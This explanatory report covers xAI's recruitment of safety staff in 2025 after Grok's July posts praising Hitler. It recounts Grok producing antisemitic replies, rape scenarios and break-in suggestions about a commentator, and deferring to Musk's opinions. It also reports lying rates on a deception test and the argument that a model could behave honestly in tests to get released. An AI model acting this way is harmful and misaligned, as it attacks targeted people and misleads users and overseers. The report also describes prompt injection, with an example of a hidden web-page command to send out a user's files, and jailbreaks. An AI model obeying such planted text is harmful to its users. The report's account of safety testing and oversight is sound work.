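# xAI's recruitment of safety staff in 2025 after the Grok incidents

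## The Grok incidents of July 2025 and the criticism of xAI's safety work

xAI is the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It owns the social network X, and its main product is the chatbot Grok, which runs on a series of language models of the same name (Grok 3, Grok 4 and so on). Grok has an app of its own, but anyone on X can also tag the account @grok in a post and get a short public answer in the same thread. On 8 July 2025 that account spent hours praising Adolf Hitler. xAI released a more capable model, Grok 4, the next evening and published no safety tests with it. About two weeks later an xAI employee wrote on X that the company "urgently" needed people for its AI safety team, the group whose task is to prevent major harms from its models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

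xAI had already had trouble with Grok that year, as Madison Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts. In February users found that Grok had orders to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation; an xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI. In May the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". Both times the fault lay in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. After the May episode xAI put its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and promised that employees could no longer change them without review.

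### The posts of 8 July

On Friday 4 July Musk wrote that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. Over the weekend the company added two instructions to Grok's public system prompt: to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, an update to other code reactivated a set of instructions that xAI had retired. According to the reconstruction in *MechaHitler*, a video by the AI-risk careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, nobody at xAI noticed until the next morning.

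Polish users noticed sooner, because Grok was answering their political questions with obscenities. At about 8 am Pacific, an account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently a troll with a stolen photograph, celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Grok remarked on the surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase, and explained the phrase when users asked what it meant. One user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem. "Adolf Hitler, no question," Grok answered, in a since-deleted post that CBS News recorded along with several others. The bot also called itself MechaHitler, a name that NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traces to the video game Wolfenstein. Other users got it to write rape scenarios about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, and to suggest ways of breaking into his house.

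Grok praised Hitler when users baited it but condemned him in other replies the same day. In a video, 80,000 Hours suggests that the bot's live access to X made matters worse, since the screenshots that spread were of the worst replies and Grok may have picked up the persona from them. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this is a guess, because outsiders do not know how the bot works internally.

xAI turned off text replies at 3:13 pm Pacific, a little over 16 hours after the update. It deleted many of the posts, took the "politically incorrect" line out of the public prompt, and announced through Grok's account that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. Musk's explanation on Wednesday was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

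Late on Friday 11 July, xAI's staff apologized for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces their account of the cause. They had run ablations, removing instructions to see which ones produced the bad replies, and had traced the problem to three retired lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that together these lines led the bot to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo hatred already in a thread. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

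This account relies on xAI's own statements. Simon Willison, a programmer who had himself first blamed the "politically incorrect" line, pointed out in *Grok 4* (2025) that the three lines were not in the prompts xAI had published on GitHub. The openness xAI promised in May therefore did not cover the instructions that, by its own finding, caused the damage.

### What a system prompt can and cannot fix

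Developers train a chatbot's model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it, including text from racist forums. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour and refusals by showing it examples of good answers and by rewarding or penalizing its own. Post-training also teaches the model to follow a system prompt, which the software puts in front of each user's message. The model continues from the combined text, so changing one sentence of the system prompt affects every answer, even though the model itself has not changed. An instruction to match the tone of a post is harmless in a reply to a question about baseball, but in a reply to a neo-Nazi's post it amounts to an instruction to sound like a neo-Nazi.

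Editing the prompt is quick, but 80,000 Hours calls it the shallowest possible fix because everything the model learned in training is still there, and another prompt or a persistent user may bring it out again. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told reporters on the day of the Grok 4 launch that a real repair would probably require retraining. She called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" in Click2Houston's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok gets an update* (2025). She also suspected that the bot was already running an early version of Grok 4. Musk seems to have reached a similar view for a different reason. According to 80,000 Hours, he announced a few hours after the bot came back that xAI was giving up on fixing it with a better system prompt, because hours of attempts kept producing a bot too left-wing for his taste.

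People disagree about how much the prompt was to blame. In August Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, wrote to members of the House of Representatives that the incident was "a bug, plain and simple". In the letter, which Jewish Insider obtained, she said that nobody had altered the model's parameters or training data and that other services on the same model were unaffected. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a prompt tweak cannot push other companies' models into Nazism and rape fantasies, so xAI must be laxer about the model itself. Bicking overstates the contrast somewhat, since users have also talked far more heavily trained models into harmful answers. But Lim's letter does not refute his main point. If the same model behaved normally under other instructions, then the instructions set off the failure, but the model may still have been unsound. Developers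 decide in post-training how far instructions can change a model's behavior, and three fairly mild sentences changed Grok's a great deal.

Testing before release would have helped whichever side is right. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its failures before users do. Even a crude version, such as feeding the bot a few dozen provocative threads after each update, might have been enough. The tests would have had to cover the whole bot as it ran on X, because by Lim's account the fault was in the code that connected the model to X, and tests of the model alone would have missed it. Lim told the lawmakers that xAI already conducted "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok, and promised additional ones. It is hard to see what the existing evaluations consisted of if this update could go live at 11 pm and run unnoticed until morning. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter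 to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked which safety tests xAI completes before it deploys an update. According to the Office of Senator Jacky Rosen, xAI answered none of the questions in the bipartisan letter she led on the subject.

### Grok 4 and the missing model card

xAI had planned the launch of Grok 4 before the incident and went ahead with it on the evening of Wednesday 9 July. Musk told viewers of the hour-long event that the model was "better than Ph.D. level"; neither he nor his staff mentioned the previous day's posts, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) observed. The model was in fact a strong one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 73 points on its index of model ability, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at 70. It had also come out fast. Going by Musk's own posts, 80,000 Hours puts the release within about a week of the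 final training run, which leaves little time for safety tests.

Within two days users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this at the first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The displayed reasoning showed a search of X for Musk's posts, and the model answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". The system prompt did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model had connected its identity as xAI's product with xAI's owner, and xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and answered "MechaHitler". To fix both problems, xAI added a line to the system prompt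 telling Grok to form its answers independently of what Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had said. Willison also found that Grok 4's prompt still contained the "politically incorrect" instruction that xAI had removed from Grok 3 that week.

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, also called a system card, which is a developer's published report on a model's testing and risks. Other leading developers usually publish one with a major model or soon after. Beatrice Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that xAI was not among the companies that promised the White House such reports in 2023. However, it did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which include transparency about a model's capabilities and risk assessments. xAI was also late with its risk management framework, the written policy on which dangers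 it tests for and what it does about them. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) had promised an updated version within three months, but almost five months had passed when Grok 4 came out.

Two researchers at rival companies objected in public. Noor Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified* quotes Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, calling xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Barak complained that there was no system card or information about safety or dangerous-capability tests, that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". He granted that Google and OpenAI had their own problems with safety reports, but said that, unlike xAI, they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and documented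 their findings.

Both men work for xAI's competitors, and Barak wrote that he had not wanted to post for that reason. Their employers stood to gain from the criticism, so readers may discount the adjectives they used, but anyone could check that the card was missing. xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether one existed.

Dan Hendrycks, a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and an outside safety adviser to xAI, replied on X that it was "false" that the company had done no "dangerous capability evals", which test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or break into computers. He gave no results. If true, his statement disproves Marks's claim that xAI did nothing, but it does not supply the information that Barak complained was missing.

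### The documents of August 2025

xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a final risk management framework in August. Both carry the date 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch. The card was the company's first for any model. The company, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, has kept up the practice: xAI (2025) replaced the framework in December with a longer-titled successor, xAI (2026) updated that in June, and xAI has issued a card for Grok 4.6.

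xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered 60 to 71 percent of questions correctly on a test of practical virology, depending on the version, compared with about 22 percent for human experts. xAI considered biology the area of highest concern and filtered requests about biological and chemical weapons. With its safeguards on, the model answered at most 1 percent of the harmful requests in xAI's own collection, even when the tests included jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a refusal). On AgentHarm, a test in which the model can use tools to carry out malicious tasks, the figure was 14 percent. The card gives no dates for the tests, so it does not establish which of them, if any, Hendrycks had in mind in July.

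The system prompt was again the main safeguard against deception and political bias. xAI reported that instructing the model to be honest sharply reduced its lying. Even with that instruction, Grok 4 lied in 43 percent of cases on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to contradict what it otherwise says is true. The framework set the limit for releasing a model at a lying rate of just under 50 percent (xAI, 2025).

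The most detailed criticism came from ailabwatch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK does not measure the right thing, because a model with harmful goals of its own could behave honestly in a test in order to get released. Even if MASK did, the post argued, a limit of one lie in two would be far too high. The blog also reported that about a week after the card appeared, Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for a way to make sarin, a nerve agent. It later refused. The earlier compliance is hard to reconcile with an answer rate of 1 percent or less, unless bad intent was explicit in most of the requests in xAI's collection.

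The first version of the card cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had found that Grok 4 without safeguards might plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. By 22 August xAI had removed the passage without notice or explanation and left the date on the card unchanged. Since xAI itself rated the model's biological knowledge so highly, preventing such misuse depended almost entirely on whether the safeguards would hold against a determined user, and the card describes no red teaming of them. ailabwatch doubted that xAI could have done much more with its few safety staff.

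## The safety jobs xAI advertised

An xAI employee advertised the jobs in a post on X about two weeks after the release of Grok 4. Field, in *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, a September 2025 article in The Verge, quotes the employee, without naming him, as "hiring for our AI safety team". He wrote that the company "urgently" needed strong engineers and researchers "to work across all stages" of developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. When someone asked under the post, "xAI does safety?", he replied that the company was "working on it".

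Field does not quote the employee mentioning a particular vacancy, but xAI had two new ones, Safety (Alignment) and Safety (Security). Job boards date both to Friday 25 July 2025, sixteen days after the launch of Grok 4. In both advertisements, xAI told applicants that they would "work across all stages of the model development pipeline". The employee's post is worded so similarly that it was probably recruiting for these jobs.

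xAI had been advertising for safety staff since at least October 2024, and it continued to do so under various titles through the autumn of 2025.

| Job | Earliest known date | Pay | Later history of the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Engineer | Early October 2024 | $180,000–440,000 | Became Safety & Societal Impact by 1 April 2025 |
| Product Safety | 17 March 2025 | $180,000–440,000 | Left one board on 13 August 2025; open on another in January 2026 |
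| Safety & Societal Impact | 1 April 2025 | $180,000–440,000 | Left one board on 22 July 2025 |
| Safety (Alignment) | 25 July 2025 | $180,000–440,000 | Closed by mid-December 2025 |
| Safety (Security) | 25 July 2025 | $180,000–440,000 | Closed on one board; new again on another in January 2026 |
| Safety Tutor | Mid-September 2025 | $45–100 an hour | Unknown |
| Safety Post Training | 14 October 2025 | $200,000–350,000 | Closed under a second title |
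| Reasoning (Alignment) | 27 November 2025, perhaps 4 September | $180,000–440,000 | Unknown |

### The jobs on offer before July

xAI's *AI Safety Engineer* described a generalist's job. The engineer would look for safety shortcomings in Grok, build automated tests for "various potential risks", apply methods from published research, and get other teams to include safety measures in their work. xAI named no particular danger. It wanted someone who had already done exceptional work on a safety problem in machine learning, and it devoted one of the four main interviews to safety. By about March 2025, xAI had revised the advertisement slightly, adding an interview on post-training.

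Soon afterwards, xAI changed the title of its *AI Safety Engineer* listing to a title for Safety & Societal Impact. Both advertisements have the same listing number, 5898216, on one job board. On another, Built In, the web address of the later advertisement still contains the old title. Anyone counting safety vacancies from these pages would therefore count this one twice.

The text under the new name was much more specific. In its *AI Engineer & Researcher* advertisement for Safety & Societal Impact, xAI offered four subjects to choose from: truthfulness, as a defence against misinformation; political and social bias; the risk that a model helps with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber attacks; and the safety of agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The person hired would also do red teaming and improve xAI's draft risk management framework.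 xAI asked for experience studying such risks and leading research on frontier systems.

Product Safety was a separate job that involved keeping abusive or illegal content out of xAI's consumer products. A job board run by the investment firm Two Sigma Ventures dates xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Product Safety* (2025) to 17 March, almost four months before the Hitler posts. xAI wanted people with experience of "safety and moderation AI models". A moderation model runs alongside the chatbot and classifies text or images as acceptable or unacceptable, so that the software can block a bad answer before anyone sees it. The job covered multimodal systems, which handle images as well as text, and required experience of training large models across many machines.

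In the March advertisement, xAI wrote that the new hire would "pioneer research". In a later version, the *AI Engineer* advertisement for Product Safety, xAI dropped "Researcher" from the title and most mentions of research from the description, but hardly changed the list of tasks.

### Alignment and Security

For the Alignment job, xAI wanted someone to measure and steer Grok's "propensities for deception, sycophancy, and power-seeking", meaning its tendencies to do these things of its own accord. Deception means leading people to believe something that the model treats as false. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Power-seeking includes, for example, an agent giving itself access to accounts or computers it does not need for its task. Researchers measure these tendencies by putting the model in situations where the bad behaviour would be useful to it and counting how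 often it occurs. xAI wanted these tests to be "ecologically valid", which means close enough to real use that the results apply there.

The other tasks in the Alignment job were to keep Grok truthful "even in adverse situations" and to write and enforce consistent rules for the company's models and products. xAI expected the same person to work on those rules with lawyers, organize data collection from human raters, try new training methods and ship updates to users, tasks that a larger company would divide among several people.

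xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Security)* (2025) covered threats from people with bad intentions. Its first subject was "catastrophic misuse", and its examples were chemical and biological weapons and large cyberattacks. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with these, filter out the requests before they reach the model, or do both. The second subject was robustness to new methods of attack, such as new jailbreaks.

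The third was defending tool use against prompt injection. A chatbot that can search the web or read email takes in text written by strangers, which may contain hidden commands. For example, a web page might include a line, invisible to human readers, that tells any AI model to send the user's files to a certain address. The model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden command. The last subject was automated red teaming, in which software continuously attacks the model and scores its replies. A second model usually invents the attacks, and people can then spend their time on the failures the software finds.

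xAI asked for the same things in both jobs: strong software engineering, a background in post-training or in evaluating frontier systems, and a willingness to pick up new skills. Evidence of earlier work on safety, which the company had wanted in 2024, was no longer on the list. The interview about safety had gone too, and two general sessions on solving problems with language models had taken its place. The application form for both jobs did include the question "what is the most urgent problem in AI safety right now?", next to a request for a hundred words on the applicant's proudest piece of work. xAI aimed to take candidates through the main interviews within a week.

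The advertised pay was $180,000 to $440,000 a year, the same range xAI had offered in 2024, so it gave no sign that the company had become desperate for safety staff in July. The range was still generous. In mid-August, one job board listed xAI's *AI Engineer & Researcher* opening in Alignment alongside an xAI job for a software engineer on AI products, which had the same minimum but a maximum of $280,000.

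### Misleading titles in the autumn

In October xAI advertised a job in its "Applied Safety team", building models that detect abuse, spam, fraud and child-safety violations under X's terms of service. The advertisement, xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety Post Training* (2025), lists no duties concerning the post-training of Grok, although the job title sounds like the core of the AI safety team's work. The page gives the location as Palo Alto at the top and Manila further down. The same text also appeared as xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety*.

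The reverse happened to the Alignment job when xAI advertised a very similar one in the autumn without "safety" in its title, *Member of Technical Staff, Reasoning (Alignment)* (2025). The new job still included work on deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, as well as realistic tests, but no longer included work on rules for models and products. xAI no longer asked for a background in post-training or evaluation, only for good engineers who did not mind looking through data by hand. It also replaced the July text's reference to truth-seeking with training Grok "to act in accordance with its design", a weaker standard because it depends on what xAI designs Grok to do. The company may have moved alignment work into the team that trains Grok to reason, or may only have renamed a vacancy.

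xAI's *Safety Tutor* job is hourly and belongs to safety operations, the staff who review content, enforce rules and label data, rather than to the engineers who change the model. Tutors would label and annotate examples that train Grok to resist misuse, and xAI wanted people who knew how to jailbreak a model and cared about radiological and biological weapons. The pay comes to $94,000 to $208,000 a year at forty hours a week. xAI had posted the job online by mid-September as an *AI Tutor* position in AI safety. It covers some of the same subjects as the Security job, but a tutor supplies training examples and does not decide how xAI uses them.

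### What the dates can establish

The 25 July date for the two main jobs is fairly reliable. Two Sigma Ventures' job board lists it for Security, the careers site Rise lists it for xAI's *AI Engineer & Researcher* job in Alignment, and the board that showed the Alignment job in mid-August listed it as three weeks old. But boards can lag behind the employer, so xAI may have posted the two advertisements somewhat before the 25th. The AI Safety Engineer job was online by early October 2024, yet one board dates xAI's *AI Safety Engineer* to 17 October, presumably of the same year. The lag may be nearly three months for Reasoning (Alignment), which the board dates to 27 November, although a number in the page's address looks like 4 September.

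Removal dates are even less informative. The Safety & Societal Impact job disappeared from Built In shortly after midnight on 22 July. xAI may have filled it, but more likely rewrote it, because replacements covering truthfulness, agents, and chemical, biological and cyber misuse appeared three days later. The Product Safety job disappeared from Built In's San Francisco site on 13 August, but in January 2026 another job board was still taking applications for xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Product Safety*, which it listed as five months old. That would mean it was posted in August, at about the time the older page disappeared. The simplest explanation is again that xAI changed the title.

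A closed listing also doesn't show that xAI hired anyone. The job board of the investment firm 8VC marks xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Alignment)* and *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Security)* as closed, but the Security job was back on a different board in January 2026, in a listing that was one day old. xAI may have hired somebody and wanted more people, or it may have found nobody. None of the advertisements gives the number of openings.

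### The advertised work and the July failure

Of the advertised tasks, automated red teaming had the best chance of catching the July failure early. In the Security advertisement, xAI described systems "to continually red team models and products". Testing products mattered because, by the company's own account, the fault was in the code around the model. A program that kept sending provocative threads to the live bot and scoring its replies could have raised the alarm long before the Polish users did. It would have needed the bot's real instructions, scoring that counted hate speech as a failure, and someone with the authority to switch the bot off at night. The rest of the Security job was about weapons, cyberattacks and hijacked tools, and a red-teaming system built only for those would have missed the praise of Hitler.

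The Product Safety job was more relevant to stopping the posts than to explaining them, because a moderation model can block an unacceptable reply without identifying why the chatbot produced it. The ban on hate speech that xAI announced during the incident was a check of this kind. xAI had been advertising for experts in moderation models since March, well before the scandal. Moderation would not have caught everything, since a phrase like "every damn time" looks innocent unless the filter also checks the surname it refers to.

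The Alignment job's subjects included sycophancy, which comes closest to Musk's own diagnosis that Grok had been "too eager to please". The Irish Times (2025) connects his remark with an industry-wide problem. Developers train models partly on users' approval, in the simplest case a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a model can learn to seek approval even when this makes its answers less accurate. OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025 for that reason.

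But in July, Grok had also been instructed to match the tone of the thread, so a sycophancy test run with ordinary instructions might not have revealed a problem. An alignment researcher could have changed how far the model follows such an instruction. The Alignment job therefore addressed the cause only if Bicking was right that the model itself was at fault.

Political and social bias had made up a quarter of the Safety & Societal Impact job, but neither of the new advertisements mentioned it after xAI's July rewrite. The rewrite came two weeks after a change meant to make Grok less deferential to the media had ended in antisemitic output. xAI did not abandon the subject, since the Grok 4 model card of August covers political bias.

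Much of the rest of the advertised work concerns other problems. Preventing help with weapons would not have stopped the posts of 8 July, but it bears directly on Barak's objection that Grok 4 gave advice on chemical weapons. Power-seeking is a concern for systems more autonomous than a bot that replies to posts. Work on prompt injection is partly relevant. Grok 4 took its "MechaHitler" surname from a web search, but nobody had planted a command there, and a model that has learned to distrust instructions in a web page might still believe a false statement in one.

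xAI said the July incident happened because retired instructions returned to Grok unnoticed, but none of its engineering advertisements covered preventing this. That task requires someone to compare the instructions about to go live with the approved ones, with the power to hold back the release. The 2024 AI Safety Engineer role came closest, since it involved making sure other teams built in safety measures. The task may well belong to the ordinary engineers who run Grok, in which case filling every safety vacancy on the list might not have prevented the incident.

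## How the timing of the hiring was read

Field's article in The Verge appears to be the only press report of the July post. It came out about seven weeks later and gave the post one paragraph. Its readers could easily conclude that xAI went looking for safety staff because Grok had praised Hitler. Two other explanations also fit the facts. xAI may have been late but serious about dangers much larger than offensive posts, or it may have been recruiting all along, and outsiders noticed only after a scandal.

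### Repair after harm

Press coverage described xAI's safety hiring as a response to Grok's behavior before July 2025. In April, Business Insider linked the hiring to Grok's racial slurs, and *Musk's xAI hires safety teams to tame Grok amid slur controversy*, from the trade site Outsource Accelerator, repeated the link. It reported that xAI was hiring more safety staff while the chatbot drew criticism for slurs and "NSFW" (not safe for work) replies, and that the company wanted people to red-team the system. The vacancy was probably the Safety & Societal Impact role, which xAI had listed by 1 April.

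Field saw the July post as part of a similar pattern, in which xAI makes a hasty change to Grok, something goes wrong in public, and the company makes another hasty change. The article calls this "patchwork". Alice Qian Zhang, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, told Field that the approach was "difficult to justify", because intervening early is easier than fixing things after the harm is done. She thought xAI should look for the general weakness behind an incident. Ben Cumming, communications director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, was alarmed that AI companies do not feel obliged to show even "the bare minimum, safety-wise".

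Neither Cumming nor Qian Zhang comments on the hiring in the article. Cumming was talking about safety reports and Qian Zhang about the repairs to Grok. Field links the scandal to the recruitment only by placing the employee's post between their remarks. Field never states that one caused the other, and describes the employee's post as following the release of Grok 4 rather than the Hitler posts.

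The best evidence for the repair explanation is xAI's own risk management framework. In it, xAI counted Grok's presence on X as a safety measure because the public can scrutinize the bot there and the company can watch and respond quickly. xAI called this "an accelerant" for finding and reducing risks. A company that relies on public use to find problems might well hire safety staff after those problems appear.

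### A late but serious effort

The jobs covered much more than offensive posts, including weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models. A copy of the Security advertisement on the job board FindRoles mentions risks from both "misuse and misalignment", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A company that only wanted to stop embarrassing posts would not need a specialist in prompt injection. When asked "xAI does safety?", the employee answered "Working on it", which also suggests that the hiring was more than publicity, since a publicist would be unlikely to concede that the work was unfinished.

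xAI's August documents show that some of its safety work was unfinished. In the model card, xAI admitted that earlier versions of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes and easy to hijack through injected instructions, two problems the Security job covered. The framework concentrated on events that could kill more than a hundred people or do over $1 billion in damage. With outside experts, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, xAI had identified five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which its filters should block detailed help. It was still trying to make a similar list for cyberattacks. It was also still developing "naturalistic" tests of how its models behave, much like the realistic tests in the Alignment advertisement.

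Grok 4's abilities offer one explanation for the hurry. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reported that, until about three months earlier, AI companies had said their models lacked dangerous capabilities. By 27 August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Once a developer can no longer say its model is too weak to be dangerous, it needs working safeguards and people to build them. According to ailabwatch, Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails when it came out. If so, xAI urgently needed security staff from the evening of 9 July, regardless of what Grok had posted the day before.

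ailabwatch was not persuaded that xAI was in earnest. The blog argued that even with enough staff the company would lack the understanding or the will to prepare for the critical problems. One passage in the framework supports this doubt. xAI wrote that its models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings, and it named sycophancy as one of those propensities. Six weeks earlier Musk had explained the Hitler posts by saying that Grok was "too eager to please". The two statements are hard to reconcile, and a company that took the incident seriously as a safety failure would at least have tried.

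### Recruitment already under way

Judging by the dates, the July recruitment was probably just a continuation of earlier hiring, though nobody seems to have argued this in print. xAI had been advertising for safety staff for nine months before the Hitler posts, and the two July job ads were probably a rewrite of an older one.

Outsource Accelerator quotes a listing in which xAI sought "talented researchers and engineers to improve the safety of our AI systems", and xAI used the same sentence in the Alignment advertisement in July. On this view, the employee was publicizing vacancies that xAI would have had anyway, and a journalist took an interest in them because of MechaHitler.

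### What the earlier hiring and the word "urgently" show

xAI was already advertising for safety staff before Grok's Hitler posts, so those posts did not start the search. The spring advertisements may still have been an attempt to repair the damage from an earlier scandal, since Grok's slurs were in the news by April. Only the October 2024 listing clearly predates the run of incidents in 2025.

xAI was also under pressure over its safety paperwork before the summer. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported on 13 May that a watchdog group called The Midas Project had noticed the overdue risk management framework. Improving the draft was among the duties of the Safety & Societal Impact job, so that vacancy had a purpose unconnected with slurs.

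Nine months of advertising is not proof of steady growth either, since xAI may have had trouble finding anyone.

The July change to the text of the job ads is better evidence. If xAI had rewritten the ads in response to the Hitler posts, hate speech or bias should have become more prominent. Instead, the new text dropped political and social bias and added prompt injection and power-seeking. This counts heavily against the idea that the scandal determined what the jobs were, though the scandal may still have affected when they appeared. xAI could have had a rewrite half finished and hurried it out because its managers were suddenly thinking about safety.

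The word "urgently" is weak evidence of why xAI was hiring. One employee used it in a post meant to attract applicants, and people who recruit on social media often make vacancies sound urgent. The advertised pay had not gone up. The post suggests that he thought the team was short of people, but a scandal, the release of a dangerous model, or nine months of unsuccessful recruiting could each explain that. He gave no reason in the words that Field quotes.

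### Other pressures in July

On 14 July xAI announced a contract with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received contracts with the same ceiling, all for developing AI agents across a "variety of mission areas". xAI also offered to build models for classified settings and supply engineers with security clearances. Prompt injection is a serious danger for agents on a military network, so the contract was a good reason to hire for the Security job, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon asked for this. The Pentagon made the award a week after the Hitler posts, which evidently did not prevent the deal.

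Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the contract in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 10 September, too late to have influenced the hiring. According to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), she complained that Grok did not appear to apply customary safety filters. She asked Hegseth to tell her by 24 September what xAI would do under the contract, whether officials had discussed it with Musk while he worked for the government, and who would be accountable for failures caused by Grok. The Pentagon's only comment, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*, was that it replies to members of Congress directly. The letter's main connection with the recruitment is that it prompted Field's article.

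The bipartisan letter about Grok's antisemitism, dated 21 July, is a better candidate for what prompted the hiring. Fourteen senators and two members of the House signed the copy on the Senate's website (U.S. Senate, 2025). They gave Musk until 11 August to explain, among other things, whether any test before an update covered antisemitism or violence against Jews, what checks xAI had added after the May episode, and whether there had been warning signs before the July update. The old safety job disappeared from one job board the day after the letter, and the new ones appeared that Friday.

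The lawmakers' questions and the two new jobs covered different subjects, which is a reason to doubt that the dates are connected. The lawmakers did not ask about weapons, prompt injection or the number of safety staff, and xAI did not list hate speech among the subjects of either job. Three weeks would also have been very little time to hire somebody and have new test results ready for the reply.

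Of the outside pressures, European law best explains both the date and the content of the jobs, though the only evidence is that they coincide. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* explains that the European Union published a voluntary code of practice on 10 July, ahead of legal obligations that took effect on 2 August. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the handful of companies with the most powerful models, which must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that xAI said on 31 July it would sign that chapter, and the European Commission lists it as having signed only that one. Signing gives a company more certainty about whether it complies with the law. xAI posted the two jobs eight days before the obligations began, and in the Grok 4 model card it mentioned having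 customers in the EU.

Researchers' criticism of Grok 4 may also have mattered. In Nolan's article of 17 July, eight days before the new advertisements, Marks wondered which evaluations xAI had run and whether the results would "necessitate additional safeguards". The Security job was largely about building such safeguards. xAI also needed to recruit from the critics' profession, so it had a practical reason to show them that it took safety seriously. The hiring would still be an attempt to repair harm, in this case to xAI's standing among researchers after the launch of Grok 4.

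The xAI vacancy that did attract press attention in July was for an engineering job, unrelated to safety, on the company's AI companions, which are characters that users can chat with.

### The Verge's out-of-date statements

Field's article is almost the only coverage of the July post, so its mistakes affect how the post looks. Field wrote that xAI had released no safety report or system card for Grok 4. On biological and chemical weapons, Field added that xAI "has not alluded to having any such framework" and had not publicly acknowledged any safeguards.

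All of this was wrong by 10 September, when Field's article appeared. xAI had described its weapons filters in both the model card and the final framework of 20 August. xAI may have released these documents after the date printed on them, but Stein-Perlman was citing its position on biological weapons by 27 August. The statement about the framework would have been doubtful even in July, since xAI had published a draft in February. According to ailabwatch, that draft contained thresholds for test results that the final version lacks.

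The most likely explanation is that Field worked from an old draft. The article dates the Hitler posts to "last month", which would have been correct in August, so Field may have written most of it before the documents came out and added Warren's letter later. DefenseScoop then repeated the claim about missing protections and credited The Verge.

xAI published both the card and the framework within four weeks of posting the jobs, which makes the reply "working on it" look fairly accurate rather than like an excuse. Four weeks is too short for new recruits to have done much of the work, so people already at xAI or advising it probably did most of it, and had probably started before the employee's post. Qian Zhang's complaint to Field that "you cannot just adjust the system prompt for everything that happens" still applies, however, because according to the card xAI still relied mainly on the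 system prompt to keep Grok from deceiving its users.

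## What became of the safety team

xAI's recruitment in July 2025 did not visibly enlarge its AI safety team. Public figures for the team's size are very low, and they come from former employees and unnamed sources.

### How many people worked on AI safety

In February 2026 Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published an investigation of xAI in The Washington Post, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, based on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X. Citing two unnamed people, they reported that the AI safety team had "just two or three people for most of 2025". Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

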